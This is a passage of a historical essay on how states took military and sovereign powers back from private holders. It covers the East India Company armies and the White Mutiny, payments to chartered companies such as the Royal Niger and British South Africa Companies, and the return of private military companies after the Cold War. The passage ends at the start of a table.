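Thomson argues that mercenary armies ended because governments wanted sole control over their people's military service and neutrality gave them grounds to claim it, while others credit the fighting quality of citizens or moral disapproval. A country can stay neutral only if the states at war accept its neutrality. Once the United States had set a higher standard of neutrality, other governments had reason to meet it, and doing so increased their power at home. As more states restricted foreign service, there were fewer places to hire an army.

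She counts forty-nine states that passed permanent restrictions between 1794 and 1938. She tests and rejects the simpler explanation that they did so only to stay out of particular wars. Of twenty Latin American states, only two passed their laws during a war in the region and three more within a year or two of one. None did so during the First World War. She concludes that these were weak governments trying to stop their citizens from plotting with other states or raising armies of their own.

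This is a good explanation of why states passed the laws. The dates are less favorable to the further claim that the laws ended the trade:

| State | Part in the mercenary trade | Permanent law on foreign service |
|---|---|---|
| France | Abolished its foreign regiments in 1792 | 1804 |
| Prussia | Stopped recruiting abroad in 1813 | None before the German law of 1871 |
| Britain | Last raised a large foreign force in 1854 | Before 1800, with new acts in 1819 and 1870 |
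| Switzerland | Its citizens joined that British force | 1853, with a further law in 1859 |
| Hesse-Cassel | Rented regiments to Britain in 1776 | None |

France and Prussia gave up foreign troops when most of Europe had no neutrality or foreign enlistment laws. By the middle of the nineteenth century, only a third of states had them. Britain could still hire 16,500 Germans, Italians and Swiss for the Crimean War, which supports Avant's objection that the market remained open to buyers. The one important exception was the United States, where a neutrality law obstructed British recruitment and the government expelled the British minister in 1856 over the attempt.

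Many of the laws allowed foreign service with the government's permission, which is a bigger problem for Thomson's case than weak enforcement. A prince who rented out his own regiments had given permission by definition, so such a law would not have stopped the Hessians. Weak enforcement matters less because the men whom juries acquitted were mostly volunteers and adventurers, not soldiers in hired regiments.

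The international duty of neutrality, which became stricter over the same period, could have stopped their prince from renting out regiments. Fenwick explains that in the seventeenth century a ruler could let one side raise troops in his territory, refuse the other, and still count as neutral if an earlier treaty had promised the troops. In 1737 the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek still thought buying soldiers in a friendly country was as lawful as buying munitions there. By the time of the Geneva award, a government that rented a regiment to one side could hardly have claimed to be neutral. Liu and Kinsey also connect the limits on mercenaries to freedom of movement, which may help explain why governments that would no longer supply regiments still let individuals leave to fight.

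## The British Crown takes over the East India Company's armies, 1858 to 1861

Just before the Indian rebellion of 1857, the English East India Company employed nearly 250,000 Indian soldiers and about 14,000 Europeans. The British Crown took over this force between 1858 and 1861. By 1858 Parliament had spent eighty-five years taking control of the Company's decisions, so the Company had little authority left to defend. The most organized resistance to the transfer came from the Company's own British soldiers, who objected to being moved to a new employer without being asked.

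### The three armies

The Company governed India through three presidencies, Bengal, Madras and Bombay, each with its own army. Ilbert (1916), in *The Government of India*, dates the real beginning of these forces to 1748, during a war with France. The Company copied the French by raising a small body of sepoys, or Indian infantrymen, at Madras. It added a European force of spare sailors and men it had smuggled aboard its ships in England. In its earliest wars it relied mainly on Europeans. In 1765, after the Company's victories at Plassey and Buxar, the Mughal emperor granted it the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, and Indian taxes could pay for a much larger army.

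Sir Charles Wood, the secretary of state for India, described the forces to the House of Commons in June 1860, in a speech printed in Hansard. Each presidency had Indian regiments of infantry, cavalry and artillery. The Company also kept European infantry and artillery, and regiments of the Queen's army served beside them. In 1852 there were 28,000 Queen's troops in India and 14,000 Company Europeans. On these figures, Indian soldiers outnumbered all Europeans by about six to one, and the Company's Europeans by about eighteen to one. World History Encyclopedia's *Sepoy Mutiny* gives the Company 45,000 British soldiers in 1857, but that number probably includes the Queen's regiments.

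Indian revenues paid for all of these troops and for the depots in Britain that trained recruits for the Queen's regiments in India. The governor-general and his council directed the armies. According to an 1856 gazetteer on The Victorian Web, the council's five members included the commander-in-chief and one of the Company's military officers.

An Indian regiment officially had twenty-six European officers, but many were away working as judges, tax collectors, diplomats or engineers. Sir Patrick Grant, the commander-in-chief at Madras, complained that officers thought of little except escaping from their regiments, and that this made them indifferent to their men.

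### Control before takeover

Parliament began to regulate the Company's army well before it governed the Company's territory. An act of 1754 set penalties for mutiny and desertion in the Company's forces and let the king issue articles of war for them. After the grant of 1765, members of Parliament questioned whether a trading company could acquire a territory of its own. In 1767 they limited its dividend to 10 percent and charged it £400,000 a year to keep its conquests and revenues for two more years. Five later acts removed most of its independence:

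| Act | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Sole choice of the government in Bengal, and the privacy of its letters on military affairs | Its trade, its armies and most appointments |
| 1784 | The final say on how to govern India | Its trade, most appointments and daily management |
| 1813 | Its monopoly of trade with India | Its monopoly of trade with China |
| 1833 | All its remaining trade | The government of India, as trustee for the Crown |
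| 1853 | Appointments to the civil service | The government of India until Parliament decided otherwise, and the choice of most military cadets |

The act of 1773 began with a complaint that the Company's charters had failed to prevent "various abuses" (Internet History Sourcebooks, *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations*). It created a governor-general and council, whom the Company and the government chose between them. The directors also had to give a minister signed copies of everything about civil or military affairs in the letters they received from India (extract in Milestone Documents, *British Regulating Act*). Ministers could now learn what the armies were doing, although the letters took months to arrive.

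In 1784 William Pitt's government set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could overrule the Company's directors. The Board could also send secret orders to India through a small committee of directors, without telling the rest. The Company still hired, paid and promoted its soldiers, but ministers could decide whom they fought.

The acts of 1813 and 1833 dealt mainly with trade, but they also changed the army's purpose. After 1833 the Company had no commerce left to protect, and its army served only to hold and extend territory the Company governed for the Crown. The 1833 act also put the whole civil and military government of India under the governor-general in council. The directors kept their right to make appointments, so they still influenced who became an officer.

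In 1853 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, asked for three more European regiments. Wood, who was president of the Board of Control, consulted the commander-in-chief of the British army before he agreed, and Parliament then raised the legal limit on the Company's European troops in India to 20,000. The Company therefore needed a minister's approval and an act of Parliament to enlarge the European part of its own army. But ministers seem to have made little use of their power to supervise the Indian regiments closely. Wood recalled only one other Indian military question from his time at the Board, about the organization of the cavalry.

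In Thomson's terms, the state had taken over the decisions, but the Company still owned the force. The Company valued that ownership. At the end of the eighteenth century Lord Cornwallis, a governor-general, had wanted a single army in India, and by Wood's account the Company was strong enough to stop him.

### The rebellion and the act of 1858

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, and most of that army's Indian troops eventually joined the revolt. They had grievances over pay, promotion and their officers, and many believed that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. Civilians also rebelled across much of northern India. Britain sent reinforcements until it had about 90,000 Queen's troops in India, and the Company increased its own European troops to about 24,000. By 1860 only fifteen of the Bengal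 army's seventy-four regular infantry regiments remained.

In February 1858 Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, introduced a bill to transfer the government of India to the Crown. Wood had said beforehand that the Indian army would be only a difficulty, not an insuperable obstacle. Palmerston's government fell before the bill could pass, but Lord Derby's government passed its own version, which became law on 2 August.

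Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* attributes the change to the revolt, but adds that it was easy because the Company was already "a shadow of its former self by 1853". The revolt explains the timing well, but it is a weaker argument against private rule itself, because ministers had been able to overrule the Company's directors since 1784 and so shared responsibility for the state of the Bengal army. Britain also continued to use chartered companies. In 1889 it granted a charter to the British South Africa Company, whose police Jameson later led into the Transvaal.

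*An Act for the better Government of India* (1858) transferred the Company's territories, property and treaties to the Queen. A secretary of state took over the powers of the directors and the Board of Control, and a fifteen-member Council of India advised him. The Company's directors elected seven of the first members from among current and former directors.

The act turned the Company's forces into "the Indian Military and Naval Forces of Her Majesty", but on paper only the men's employer changed. They owed the Queen the same service they had owed the Company, in the same territory and for the same length of time. They kept their pay, pensions and prospects of promotion, and Indian revenues still paid for the forces. The government could set new terms only for future recruits.

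### The White Mutiny

At a ceremony in Allahabad on 1 November 1858, the governor-general, Lord Canning, read out the Queen's proclamation that she was taking over the government of India. Four regiments of European cavalry from the Bengal army were present, and he congratulated them on becoming "an integral part of the Royal forces". Brereton, in *The White Mutiny*, calls this premature, because a royal commission was still considering what to do with the Company's European units.

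The Company's European soldiers complained that the government had moved them from one employer to another without their consent. Recruits normally received a bounty, a cash payment for enlisting. The soldiers regarded the transfer as a new enlistment, so they wanted either a new bounty or their discharge. Many were men whom the Company had recruited during the rebellion and sent to India to train.

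The Company's troops also believed that the prime minister, Palmerston, had promised them a choice. When he introduced his bill, he told the Commons that they would keep their conditions of service, and that if they disliked the change they would "in common justice" be entitled to leave. According to a speech in Hansard by William Vansittart, a member of Parliament, a lawyer in Calcutta copied out these words and sent them to the troops at Meerut, who discussed them freely.

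The government's legal advisers had a reasonable answer, because each man had sworn the same oath as a recruit to the Queen's army, with an added reference to serving the Company. Wood argued that only that reference had lapsed, and that the rest of the oath still bound the men to obey the Queen's officers. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in July 1859 that the men had all forgotten what they had sworn, and that one of them, when shown the text, had admitted he had nothing to complain of.

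Both sides also argued over the precedent of St. Helena, where the Company had kept a regiment that the Crown took over in the 1830s. When the government later decided not to keep a local force there, it offered the men their discharge or a place in the Queen's regiments. Wood thought this precedent counted against the soldiers in India, because the St. Helena men would otherwise have had to serve anywhere in the world, whereas the men in India faced no change in where they served.

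Wood probably had the better legal case. Parliament had expressly transferred the troops and preserved their terms, and the act it passed gave them no right to leave. Palmerston's remark was about a different bill. The soldiers had a stronger claim in fairness, since the head of the government had told them in public what justice required. Many senior officers agreed with them. Wood himself told the Commons that much could be said for their view, though not for their conduct.

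The protests reached their height in the spring of 1859. Men at Meerut, Allahabad, Berhampore and other stations refused duty or demanded their discharge, with little violence. They coordinated their demands by letters between regiments, and not one soldier or non-commissioned officer warned his superiors. Sir William Mansfield, the chief of staff in India, thought the conspiracy of silence in the Bengal artillery was more complete than the sepoys' had been in 1857.

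Canning and the government in London both denied that the men had a right to what they claimed. But London left the decision to Canning, who offered every man who wanted it a discharge and passage home, without a bounty. Wood told the Commons on 10 August 1859 (Hansard) that Canning had taken account of the men's sincere belief and their mostly peaceful conduct. Wood described the episode "more as a strike than a mutiny". By then 8,000 men had claimed their discharge.

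In the end about 11,000 men left, according to the figure Wood gave the following June. They were about half of the Company's European force, which numbered between 20,000 and 24,000, depending on whether the count includes men in training, though an article in one of Charles Dickens's magazines, now on Dickens Journals Online, described them as the majority. Those who stayed received credit for two extra years of service.

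The offer ended the protest, but it was an expensive way to avoid paying the men a bounty. The government paid to ship thousands of them home, and its recruiters were waiting to enlist them again when they landed, according to a later speaker in Hansard. In August 1859 General Jonathan Peel, a former secretary for war, had predicted that many would take a new bounty and go straight back to India.

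Jamaica's governor faced a similar problem in 1716, when he recalled his privateers and they went to Nassau in the Bahamas instead. The Company's soldiers were also armed, organized and angry about a decision they had no part in. But they could leave lawfully, with their passage paid, and they had no place like Nassau to go to. This may be why the White Mutiny ended with so little bloodshed.

### Whether to keep a separate European army

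The act of 1858 transferred the Company's European troops to the Crown but did not make them part of the Queen's general army. They remained a local force that served only in India, and the government still had to decide whether to keep it.

Peel had headed the royal commission on the Indian army, which reported in March 1859. Its members agreed that India needed at least 80,000 European troops, with 50,000 of them in Bengal, and recommended about two Indian soldiers for each European. A majority wanted only regiments that could serve anywhere, but a large minority wanted to keep a local force for India alone. Wood gave the vote little weight because officers of the Queen's army and officers of the Indian army had taken opposite sides. The Spectator's *The Indian Army Report* also criticised the commission in May 1859, on the grounds that "statesmanship cannot be put in commission".

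Officials then produced several plans, which differed greatly in size:

| Plan | European troops in India | Local troops among them |
|---|---|---|
| Peel Commission majority | 80,000 | None |
| Lord Stanley, Wood's predecessor | 60,000, the minimum Wood assumed | 24,000 |
| Lord Canning | 80,000 | About 53,000 |
| Military Committee of the Council of India | 78,000 | About 52,000 |

Wood supported a local force in August 1859. He expected men who meant to spend their careers in India to learn its languages and provide the officers and administrators it needed. By June 1860 he had changed his mind, and he gave the Commons three main reasons, recorded in Hansard.

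**Discipline.** Letters from India had persuaded him that the protests were more serious than he first thought. In 1859 he had blamed raw recruits from London and the manufacturing towns, but Lord Clyde, the commander-in-chief in India, now reported that veterans of the Bengal artillery had led them. Mansfield had once favored a local army but gave up the idea after seeing what happened.

Wood worried most about what he called the "power of combination". A force that stayed permanently in one country had its own interests and time to organize around them, whereas the government could move a discontented regiment of the Queen's army elsewhere. The soldiers had shown that the men of an absorbed army could still act together against their new employer.

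The discharges had cut the local force to about 12,000 men, and its supporters insisted that it needed at least 40,000 to have any standing beside the Queen's army. Wood would therefore have had to build a largely new army and pay to train it in Britain while Queen's regiments held India. This was perhaps his strongest argument. Canning had made it possible by letting half the men leave, a concession that undermined the local army he wanted to enlarge.

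Wood had assumed that Queen's troops would cost much more than local ones. Hammack, a civilian whom the registrar general recommended as impartial, found that converting the existing local force would cost only about £114,000 more a year. Wood compared this with total spending of at least £14 million.

Defenders of the local army replied that ministers in London would strip India of troops whenever Europe needed them, as they had supposedly done during the Crimean War. Wood answered that India had only 1,600 fewer European troops in 1857 than in 1854, and that the defenders' own plan would still let London withdraw 20,000 Queen's troops. The first point rebutted the Crimean example, but neither answered the main objection, because under Wood's plan London could withdraw every European soldier in India, not just a third.

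The Council of India's Military Committee argued that with two European forces, the government could use one to check the other. Wood was appalled and said that if British rule depended on turning half its European troops against the rest, it would be better to leave India the next day.

Critics also suspected that the dispute was about jobs. Under the act of 1858, the secretary of state made two of every seventeen nominations for ordinary military cadets, and each of the fifteen members of the Council of India made one. Peel told the Commons in 1859 that the Council wanted a larger local army so that it could fill the posts. Nearly half of the first Council came from the Company's directors, so some directors kept part of their old patronage after the Company's rule ended. The Council may still have been right about the army, and Canning, who had no such nominations to protect, agreed with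 it.

Experienced officials disagreed too. Wood listed eminent men on both sides, including Sir James Outram, who favoured a local army, and Lord Elphinstone, who favoured a single one. An Indian officer told him that everyone above the rank of major wanted to keep the local army, while nine-tenths of the younger officers preferred to join the Queen's. Joining the Queen's army would let them serve outside India and compete for a wider range of posts.

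Wood's bill had a single clause, which removed his power to recruit Europeans for local service in India. The Council of India opposed the plan but promised to carry it out if Parliament agreed. Parliament passed the bill in August 1860, and a commission of officers from both services worked out the details.

### The amalgamation of 1861

In 1861 the government avoided repeating its mistake of 1858 by giving the soldiers a choice. Its order of 10 April offered every European soldier in the three armies "the option of accepting General Service", according to the text in FIBIwiki's *The Amalgamation of the Royal & Indian Armies*. The offer covered artillerymen, infantry, cavalry and engineers, including some Germans in a Bombay regiment. Whole units then joined the British army. The 2nd Bombay European Regiment, for example, became the 106th Regiment of Foot in 1862.

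Officers were harder to place than soldiers. Wood wanted all the Indian regiments to use what officials called the irregular system, in which a few selected Europeans commanded and Indian officers had more responsibility. He thought it produced better discipline and knew it was cheaper. The order of 1861 cut the European officers in an Indian regiment from twenty-six to six. In a June question recorded in Hansard, a member of Parliament estimated that the cut left about 1,225 European officers without posts. Parliament had guaranteed their pay, pensions and promotion, and the government created a staff corps from which it could assign officers to Indian regiments or civil work. The officers were still complaining about their treatment in 1865.

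The Indian regiments remained separate from the British army, with their own regulations, and Indian revenues still paid for them. The government also kept the armies of Bengal, Madras and Bombay separate from one another until it merged them on 1 April 1895. Wood quoted with approval the Duke of Wellington's advice of 1812 that the three should stay distinct.

He did not explain why in that speech, but fear of another large mutiny was probably part of the reason. *Indian Polity*, by the soldier and writer George Chesney, describes a similar worry before 1857. Officials thought the regular Bengal army had grown too large for a force recruited from one area with common interests, so they raised separate local forces in newly annexed provinces such as Oudh. In 1861 the government merged its European troops so that they could not combine against it, and it seems to have kept the Indian armies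 apart for much the same reason.

### Who could hold the army to account

Parliament gained the most from the transfer. One minister now answered for the whole army in India, where previously the directors and the Board of Control had shared the responsibility. The exchanges of July and August 1859, when members questioned Wood about the soldiers' oath and the terms of their discharge, show how this worked. The act of 1858 also gave Parliament several specific powers over the army and its money:

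- The secretary of state had to present accounts of India's revenue, spending and debt every year, and an auditor reported to both houses on the money he handled in Britain.
- If he ordered the army in India to begin hostilities, he had to tell Parliament within three months, or soon after it next met.
- He could not spend Indian revenue on military operations beyond India's frontiers without the consent of both houses, except to stop an invasion or in another sudden emergency.
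- Any new terms of service for future recruits had to go before Parliament within fourteen days of its next sitting.

These rules left ministers a good deal of freedom. Parliament might hear of a war only after three months of fighting, and the government could claim that almost any expedition was urgent. The secretary of state could also send some secret orders without showing them to his Council.

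Parliament's power to refuse money, its usual means of controlling an army, was also weaker here. Henry Baillie warned the Commons in July 1859 that it would be easy to vote 80,000 men for India "because the House would not be called upon to pay them". He was worried that Britain would then lack soldiers at home, but his remark applied equally to the people who would have to pay.

Indian taxpayers paid for both the Indian and the British regiments but had no vote on either. They could sue the government as they could have sued the Company, which could help in disputes over contracts or debts but gave them no say over the army. The act required most members of the Council of India to have lived or served in India for at least ten years, but no Indian sat on it until 1907.

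Wood told the Commons in 1860 that he hoped to govern mainly through improvement and persuasion. He also wanted British military superiority to be so evident that Indians would feel it was "useless to plot and conspire against us". The Peel Commission's ratio of two Indian soldiers to each European, compared with about six to one before the rebellion, served the same purpose. The Crown had taken the army from a private company and made it more answerable to Parliament, but had also made British rule harder for Indians to resist.

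## What states paid to take sovereign powers back

The East India Company's shareholders received no new payment when the Crown took over its armies, because Parliament had settled their compensation twenty-five years earlier. Others gave up sovereign powers in return for cash, land or a share of future revenue, and some received nothing.

| Holder | What it gave up | What it received | Who paid |
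|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company, 1796–99 | Its whole business and territory | The state took over its debts | The Dutch public |
| East India Company, 1833–74 | Its trade and property, and later the government of India | £630,000 a year for forty years, then £12 million | Indian revenues |
| Privateer owners, 1856 | The chance of future commissions | Nothing | Nobody |
| Hudson's Bay Company, 1869–70 | Government of Rupert's Land and most of its land claims | £300,000 and a share of the land | Canada |
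| British army officers, 1871 | The right to sell their commissions | The price they could have sold for | British taxpayers |
| Imperial British East Africa Company, 1895 | A coastal concession and its rights inland | £250,000 | Zanzibar £200,000, Britain £50,000 |
| Royal Niger Company, 1899–1900 | Government, treaties, land and mineral rights | £865,000 and half of some mining royalties | Britain, as a debt against the territories |
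| British South Africa Company, 1923–24 | Government of the Rhodesias and unsold land in the south | £3.75 million | Southern Rhodesia £2 million, Britain the rest |

### The price of East India stock

In 1833 the East India Company agreed to stop trading and to hold all its property in trust for the Crown. Under the UK Parliament's *Government Of India Act, 1833*, it kept no claim to profit except a dividend of 10.5 percent a year on its £6 million of capital stock, or £630,000. From April 1874 Parliament could redeem the dividend by paying £200 for every £100 of stock, or £12 million in all. At that price, the dividend yielded 5.25 percent a year.

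This was generous, since the British government could borrow at about 3.5 percent. If we discount the payments at that rate, the promise was worth considerably more than £12 million when it took effect in 1834:

| Part of the promise | Total paid | Value in 1834 at 3.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| £630,000 a year for forty years | £25.2 million | £13.5 million |
| Redemption in 1874 | £12 million | £3.0 million |
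| Both | £37.2 million | £16.5 million |

That comes to about £275 for each £100 of stock. The figure depends on the discount rate, and at 5.25 percent the promise would have been worth exactly £12 million. But the shareholders had little reason to use so high a rate, because India's revenues backed the dividend and ministers had agreed to a separate security fund.

The directors and the ministers argued over the size of this fund. The directors wanted about £3 million, so that with interest it would cover the redemption after forty years. At 3.5 percent, £3 million would grow to £11.9 million, which is almost enough. The ministers would go no higher than £2 million, which would grow to only £7.9 million. They also refused the directors' request that Parliament see any formal protest the Company made against the orders of the ministers' Board of Control. The shareholders did well financially,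 but the directors failed to get more public scrutiny of the government's decisions about India.

Indian taxpayers bore the cost. At their seven-day meeting, shareholders rejected an amendment against making the annuity a burden on the people of India. Charles Grant, the minister in charge, told the Commons that India could afford it. Few members heard him, and the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay complained that the House took more interest in minor violence in London than in wars in India.

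In return for the money, India's government gained the use of the Company's trading property. But the annuity also compensated shareholders for losing privileges such as their monopoly of trade with China, and that loss brought Indian taxpayers no obvious benefit.

The terms let the East India Company's shareholders demand their £12 million early, on three years' notice, if they lost the government of India after 1854. They lost it in 1858 but did not demand the money. At a 3.5 percent discount rate, waiting until 1874 was then worth about £242 per £100 of stock, compared with about £210 for demanding redemption. No price had to be set for the takeover itself because, as the opening lines of *An Act for the better Government of India* noted, the Company already held its territories and property in trust.

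In March 1873 the Commons told the Speaker to give the Company notice of redemption, according to Hansard. The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* ended the dividend on 30 April 1874. It let the secretary of state for India offer shareholders other securities in exchange for their stock, and gave him the security fund. The Company was dissolved in 1874, sixteen years after it lost its army.

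### Canada and East Africa

The Hudson's Bay Company had claimed Rupert's Land, a vast part of North America, since its charter of 1670. By a deed of 19 November 1869 it surrendered "all the rights of government" to the Crown, according to the *Rupert’s Land and North-Western Territory Order (UK)*, so that the territory could pass to Canada. Under the terms given in Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory*, Canada paid £300,000 and the company kept a total of up to 50,000 acres around its trading posts. For fifty years it could also claim up to one-twentieth of the land opened for settlement in the Fertile Belt, the farming country north of the American border.

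The land clause kept the cash price down by giving the company a share in the growth of western Canada. It also gave the company a reason to want the transfer to succeed, because its land would gain value only if settlers came.

Canada's payment secured only the company's consent. According to the University of Saskatchewan's *Rupert's Land Transfer*, nobody had consulted the Métis and First Nations people who lived in the territory, and the transfer angered many of them. The deed took effect only on 15 July 1870, a delay the Manitoba Museum attributes to political disruption at Red River, the main settlement.

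The Imperial British East Africa Company got much less. It governed a ten-mile strip of coast leased from the Sultan of Zanzibar and held treaty rights inland. Britain had declared a protectorate over Uganda in 1894 and wanted to control the route from there to the sea. According to Hansard, Sir Edward Grey, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons in June 1895 that the Sultan would buy back the coastal concession and the company's assets for £200,000, and that Britain would add £50,000 for the interior.

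Britain would also pay the Sultan £17,000 a year, made up of £11,000 in rent and 3 percent interest on his £200,000. Customs duties on the coast already brought in £15,000, so Grey expected local revenue to cover nearly all of the annual payment.

Grey said the company deserved something for opening up the country and acting against the slave trade. But the government had never promised to cover its losses, so the company could not expect all its money back. The company was also in a poor position to refuse, since it wanted to leave and its shareholders were, according to one member of Parliament, "already seriously impoverished" (Hansard).

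Another member, Henry Labouchere, asked the government to hold back the £50,000 until it knew whether France would claim compensation for Catholics in Uganda. Their complaints arose from the operations of Captain Lugard, who worked for the company. Grey refused, according to Hansard. The company could therefore take its money and leave the government to deal with any claim.

### The Royal Niger Company

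Parliament argued at length about paying the Royal Niger Company, which had governed much of what is now Nigeria under a charter of 1886. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the chancellor of the exchequer, set out the terms in 1899 (Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Consolidated Fund*). His main reason for ending the charter was the rivalry between Britain and France in the region. He feared that the company's officers, who thought first of trade, might start a war if the government let them deal freely with the French. Britain had already sent its own troops to the frontier, so two administrations were working in the same territory.

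The £865,000 had four parts:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Redeeming the territory's £250,000 debt at a 20 percent premium | £300,000 |
| Repaying what the company had spent on government beyond its customs revenue, with interest | £300,000 |
| Land, mineral rights and disruption to business | £150,000 |
| Buildings, steamers, arms and other equipment | £115,000 |

The company kept its trading business. For ninety-nine years, it would also receive half of any royalty the new government charged on minerals in a defined part of Northern Nigeria. The two sides later disagreed about what counted as a royalty, and the company claimed half of the duties on mining profits as well. The Queen revoked the charter on 28 December 1899, according to The London Gazette.

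Hicks Beach's best argument was that seizing improvements without paying for them would discourage the next company from making any. The company had paid for roughly £300,000 of administration out of its trading profits because it believed its charter was permanent. If it had expected to lose the charter, it would have spent only what it needed to protect its trade. He also argued that the shareholders had risked all their capital in an unhealthy and little-known region.

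In the debates recorded in Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill*, the Irish MP John Dillon attacked the payment and proposed cutting it to £400,000. He calculated that investors had put in only about £160,000 in cash, because the company had issued many of its shares in exchange for other firms' assets and goodwill. He said that investors take risks in the hope of profit, and that the company's investors had received a good dividend every year.

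Dillon also called the £300,000 administrative loss "bogus". Over eleven years the company had lost that much on government but made about £500,000 from trade. His criticism is partly fair, because the company collected the customs duties and also paid nearly all of them. In 1897 it paid £47,641 in import duties, while all other traders together paid £232. It could have charged itself higher duties, which would have reduced both its trading profit and the loss it later asked taxpayers to cover. But the spending itself was probably real, because the Foreign Office had received the administrative accounts every year and was satisfied that the claim was fair.

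The company's monopoly was a stronger objection. The charter forbade a monopoly, but other traders' exports, which had yielded £1,335 in duty in 1887, had fallen to nothing in 1897. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, accepted that the company had established a monopoly but held that it had stayed within its legal rights. Labouchere thought it monstrous that the government should pay for something the company had no right to create. He would have considered any compensation generous.

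The company's £10 shares sold at about par in 1897 and at £19 to £21 in 1899. One critic, quoted in Hansard, attributed the rise to the negotiations and pointed out that a member of the government owned shares. Higher profits could also explain it, since the company's trading profit rose from £68,000 in 1897 to £94,000 in 1898. But a share price that rises on news of a purchase is a poor guide to what the state should pay, and a government that wanted to buy an AI company would face the same problem.

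### A precedent for Rhodesia

Dillon warned that the British South Africa Company would use the Niger payment to demand £10 million for its own losses in Rhodesia. The company did later make a claim, but it got less than he feared. After the First World War, a commission under Lord Cave found that the company would have been owed £4,435,000 if its rule had ended in March 1918, according to *Europe and Africa*, a history of European colonization. In 1923 the company settled for £3.75 million, and the government dropped a claim of nearly £2 million for military advances made during the war.

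Southern Rhodesia's new government paid £2 million of the price (Hansard, 1923). In return it received the land the company had not yet sold or granted. The company kept its mineral rights and the estates it was developing (The Spectator, 1923).

Lord Buxton, a former governor-general of South Africa, told the House of Lords that the company had been "cut to the bone" (Hansard, 1923). This is doubtful if the government's wartime claim was sound, because the cash and the cancelled claim together came to about £5.7 million, more than Cave had found due. Shareholders had still done badly over the company's life. The public had put in nearly £14.5 million, and *Europe and Africa* reports that the company paid its first dividend, of 2.5 percent, only around the time of the settlement.

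### Why officers were paid and privateers were not

Britain also compensated individuals when it abolished the sale of army commissions in 1871. An infantry lieutenant colonel's commission officially cost £4,500, but buyers usually paid more, illegally. When the House of Lords held up the government's bill, the prime minister, William Gladstone, had the Queen end the sales by royal warrant. Officers would then get no compensation unless the Lords passed the bill, which they did.

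Officers received the value of their commissions when they left the army, including the customary illegal premium. The government expected this to cost about £8 million. The inclusion of the premium shows that a holder did not always need a sound legal claim to be compensated. The army had tolerated such premiums for decades, and officers had spent their savings expecting to get the money back.

Privateer owners had nothing comparable to sell in 1856. Commissions were temporary and revocable, and Britain and France had none in force, so the Declaration of Paris took away only the chance of getting one in the future. The owners kept their ships and could use them for trade.

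A charter gave its holder a much better claim to compensation, because investors had relied on it when they put money into land, forts and stock. The amount paid still depended on bargaining. The Dutch East India Company also had a charter, but it was bankrupt by the 1790s, so its shareholders had no profitable business to withhold when the state took over its debts and territory. The Niger company had more to bargain with, because the government wanted its profits, its land along the river and its hundreds of treaties.

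The South Africa Company's case suggests that insolvency weakens a claim for compensation more than poor profits do. The company had hardly ever made money for its shareholders, but it could keep governing Rhodesia during the legal dispute, and a commission's finding supported its claim. The East Africa Company could not keep governing its territory and had no such finding.

Political influence is harder to measure. Army officers had friends and relatives in both houses of Parliament, and the East India Company had supporters there too. But most of the well-connected holders also owned something the state wanted, so these cases do not show how much their connections added to the price.

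### What the payments bought

Paying the holders of sovereign powers made it easier to get their agreement. In 1833 the East India Company's shareholders approved the main terms by a very large majority, and ministers gained control of its property without litigation. The Hudson's Bay Company signed a deed that settled a two-century-old claim. Without such agreements, the state would have had to prove in court which rights had always belonged to it and which the company could keep.

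Transfers could be slow even when the state paid, because the parties had to agree on a price. The Privy Council, then the highest court for the colonies, spent four years on the question of Rhodesia's unalienated land, and Buxton thought its judgment obscure. The settlers waited three years for self-government after voting for it. The takeover of India was faster, partly because Parliament had fixed the price of the East India Company's stock long beforehand.

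The strongest objection is that the people these companies had ruled often paid for their departure. Indian taxpayers paid the East India dividend for forty years, and the British government planned to recover the Niger payment from the Niger territories. According to Hansard (1904), it had recovered nothing by 1904 because Northern Nigeria's revenue still did not cover the cost of governing the territory. British taxpayers were carrying the debt in the meantime.

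## Private military companies since the Cold War

Nearly all European states had stopped hiring foreign regiments by 1900, but in the 1990s governments began to hire private military companies (PMCs), which sell armed or military support services under contract. Some fought wars for governments, while others guarded diplomats or drove trucks. Russia used the largest of them, the Wagner Group, in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. After Wagner's leader mutinied in 2023, Russia took over most of what the group had built.

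### Why the market returned

As in 1713, peace left many trained fighters without work. The American armed forces shrank from about 2.1 million people in 1989 to under 1.4 million in 2000, the Soviet army broke up, and South Africa disbanded the special units that had fought in Angola and Namibia. Veterans still supply much of the industry's labor. A director of the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which oversees the industry's code, estimated their share at about 85 percent from personal experience (ICoCA, *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

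Discharged soldiers cannot be the whole explanation, because far larger demobilizations followed the two world wars without producing a similar industry. Demand also changed, because many weak governments that the superpowers had armed and paid during the Cold War lost that support when it ended. In *Conceptualising Non-State Security*, Brailey (2024) finds suggestive evidence that states whose armed forces have few kinds of equipment are more likely to hire companies that offer many services and act as a cheaper surrogate army. He gives three possible reasons why Nigeria hired the South African firm STTEP to fight the Islamist group Boko Haram in 2015: Nigeria's own forces were failing, the president faced an election, and the United States had refused to send equipment.

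Rich states had smaller armies and a growing belief in outsourcing. In 2005 the US Department of Defense relied on 5.2 million contractors, compared with 1.44 million military personnel, according to Feldman (2011), in *War and Privatization*. Most of these contractors worked far from any battlefield, in places such as factories and shipyards. Feldman also reports the Congressional Budget Office's ratios for contractors in the war zones themselves:

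| American war | Contractors per soldier |
|---|---|
| Revolutionary War | 1 to 6 |
| First World War | 1 to 24 |
| Second World War | 1 to 7 |
| Korea | 1 to 2.5 |
| Vietnam | 1 to 5 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 1 to 25 |
| Bosnia | 1 to 1 |

In Iraq and Afghanistan, contractors came to outnumber soldiers. The Congressional Research Service counted about 155,000 Defense Department contractors in the two countries in March 2011, alongside 145,000 troops. The table shows that American armies had always taken many civilians with them, and that the Gulf War, which critics often use for comparison, had unusually few. Only a minority of the contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan carried weapons, but the use of some contractors for work that might require them to shoot was a bigger change than the number employed.

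Four contracts show how much the business varied. The figures are those usually cited, and the price for Wagner is the one President Vladimir Putin stated.

| Company and client | Task | Force | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
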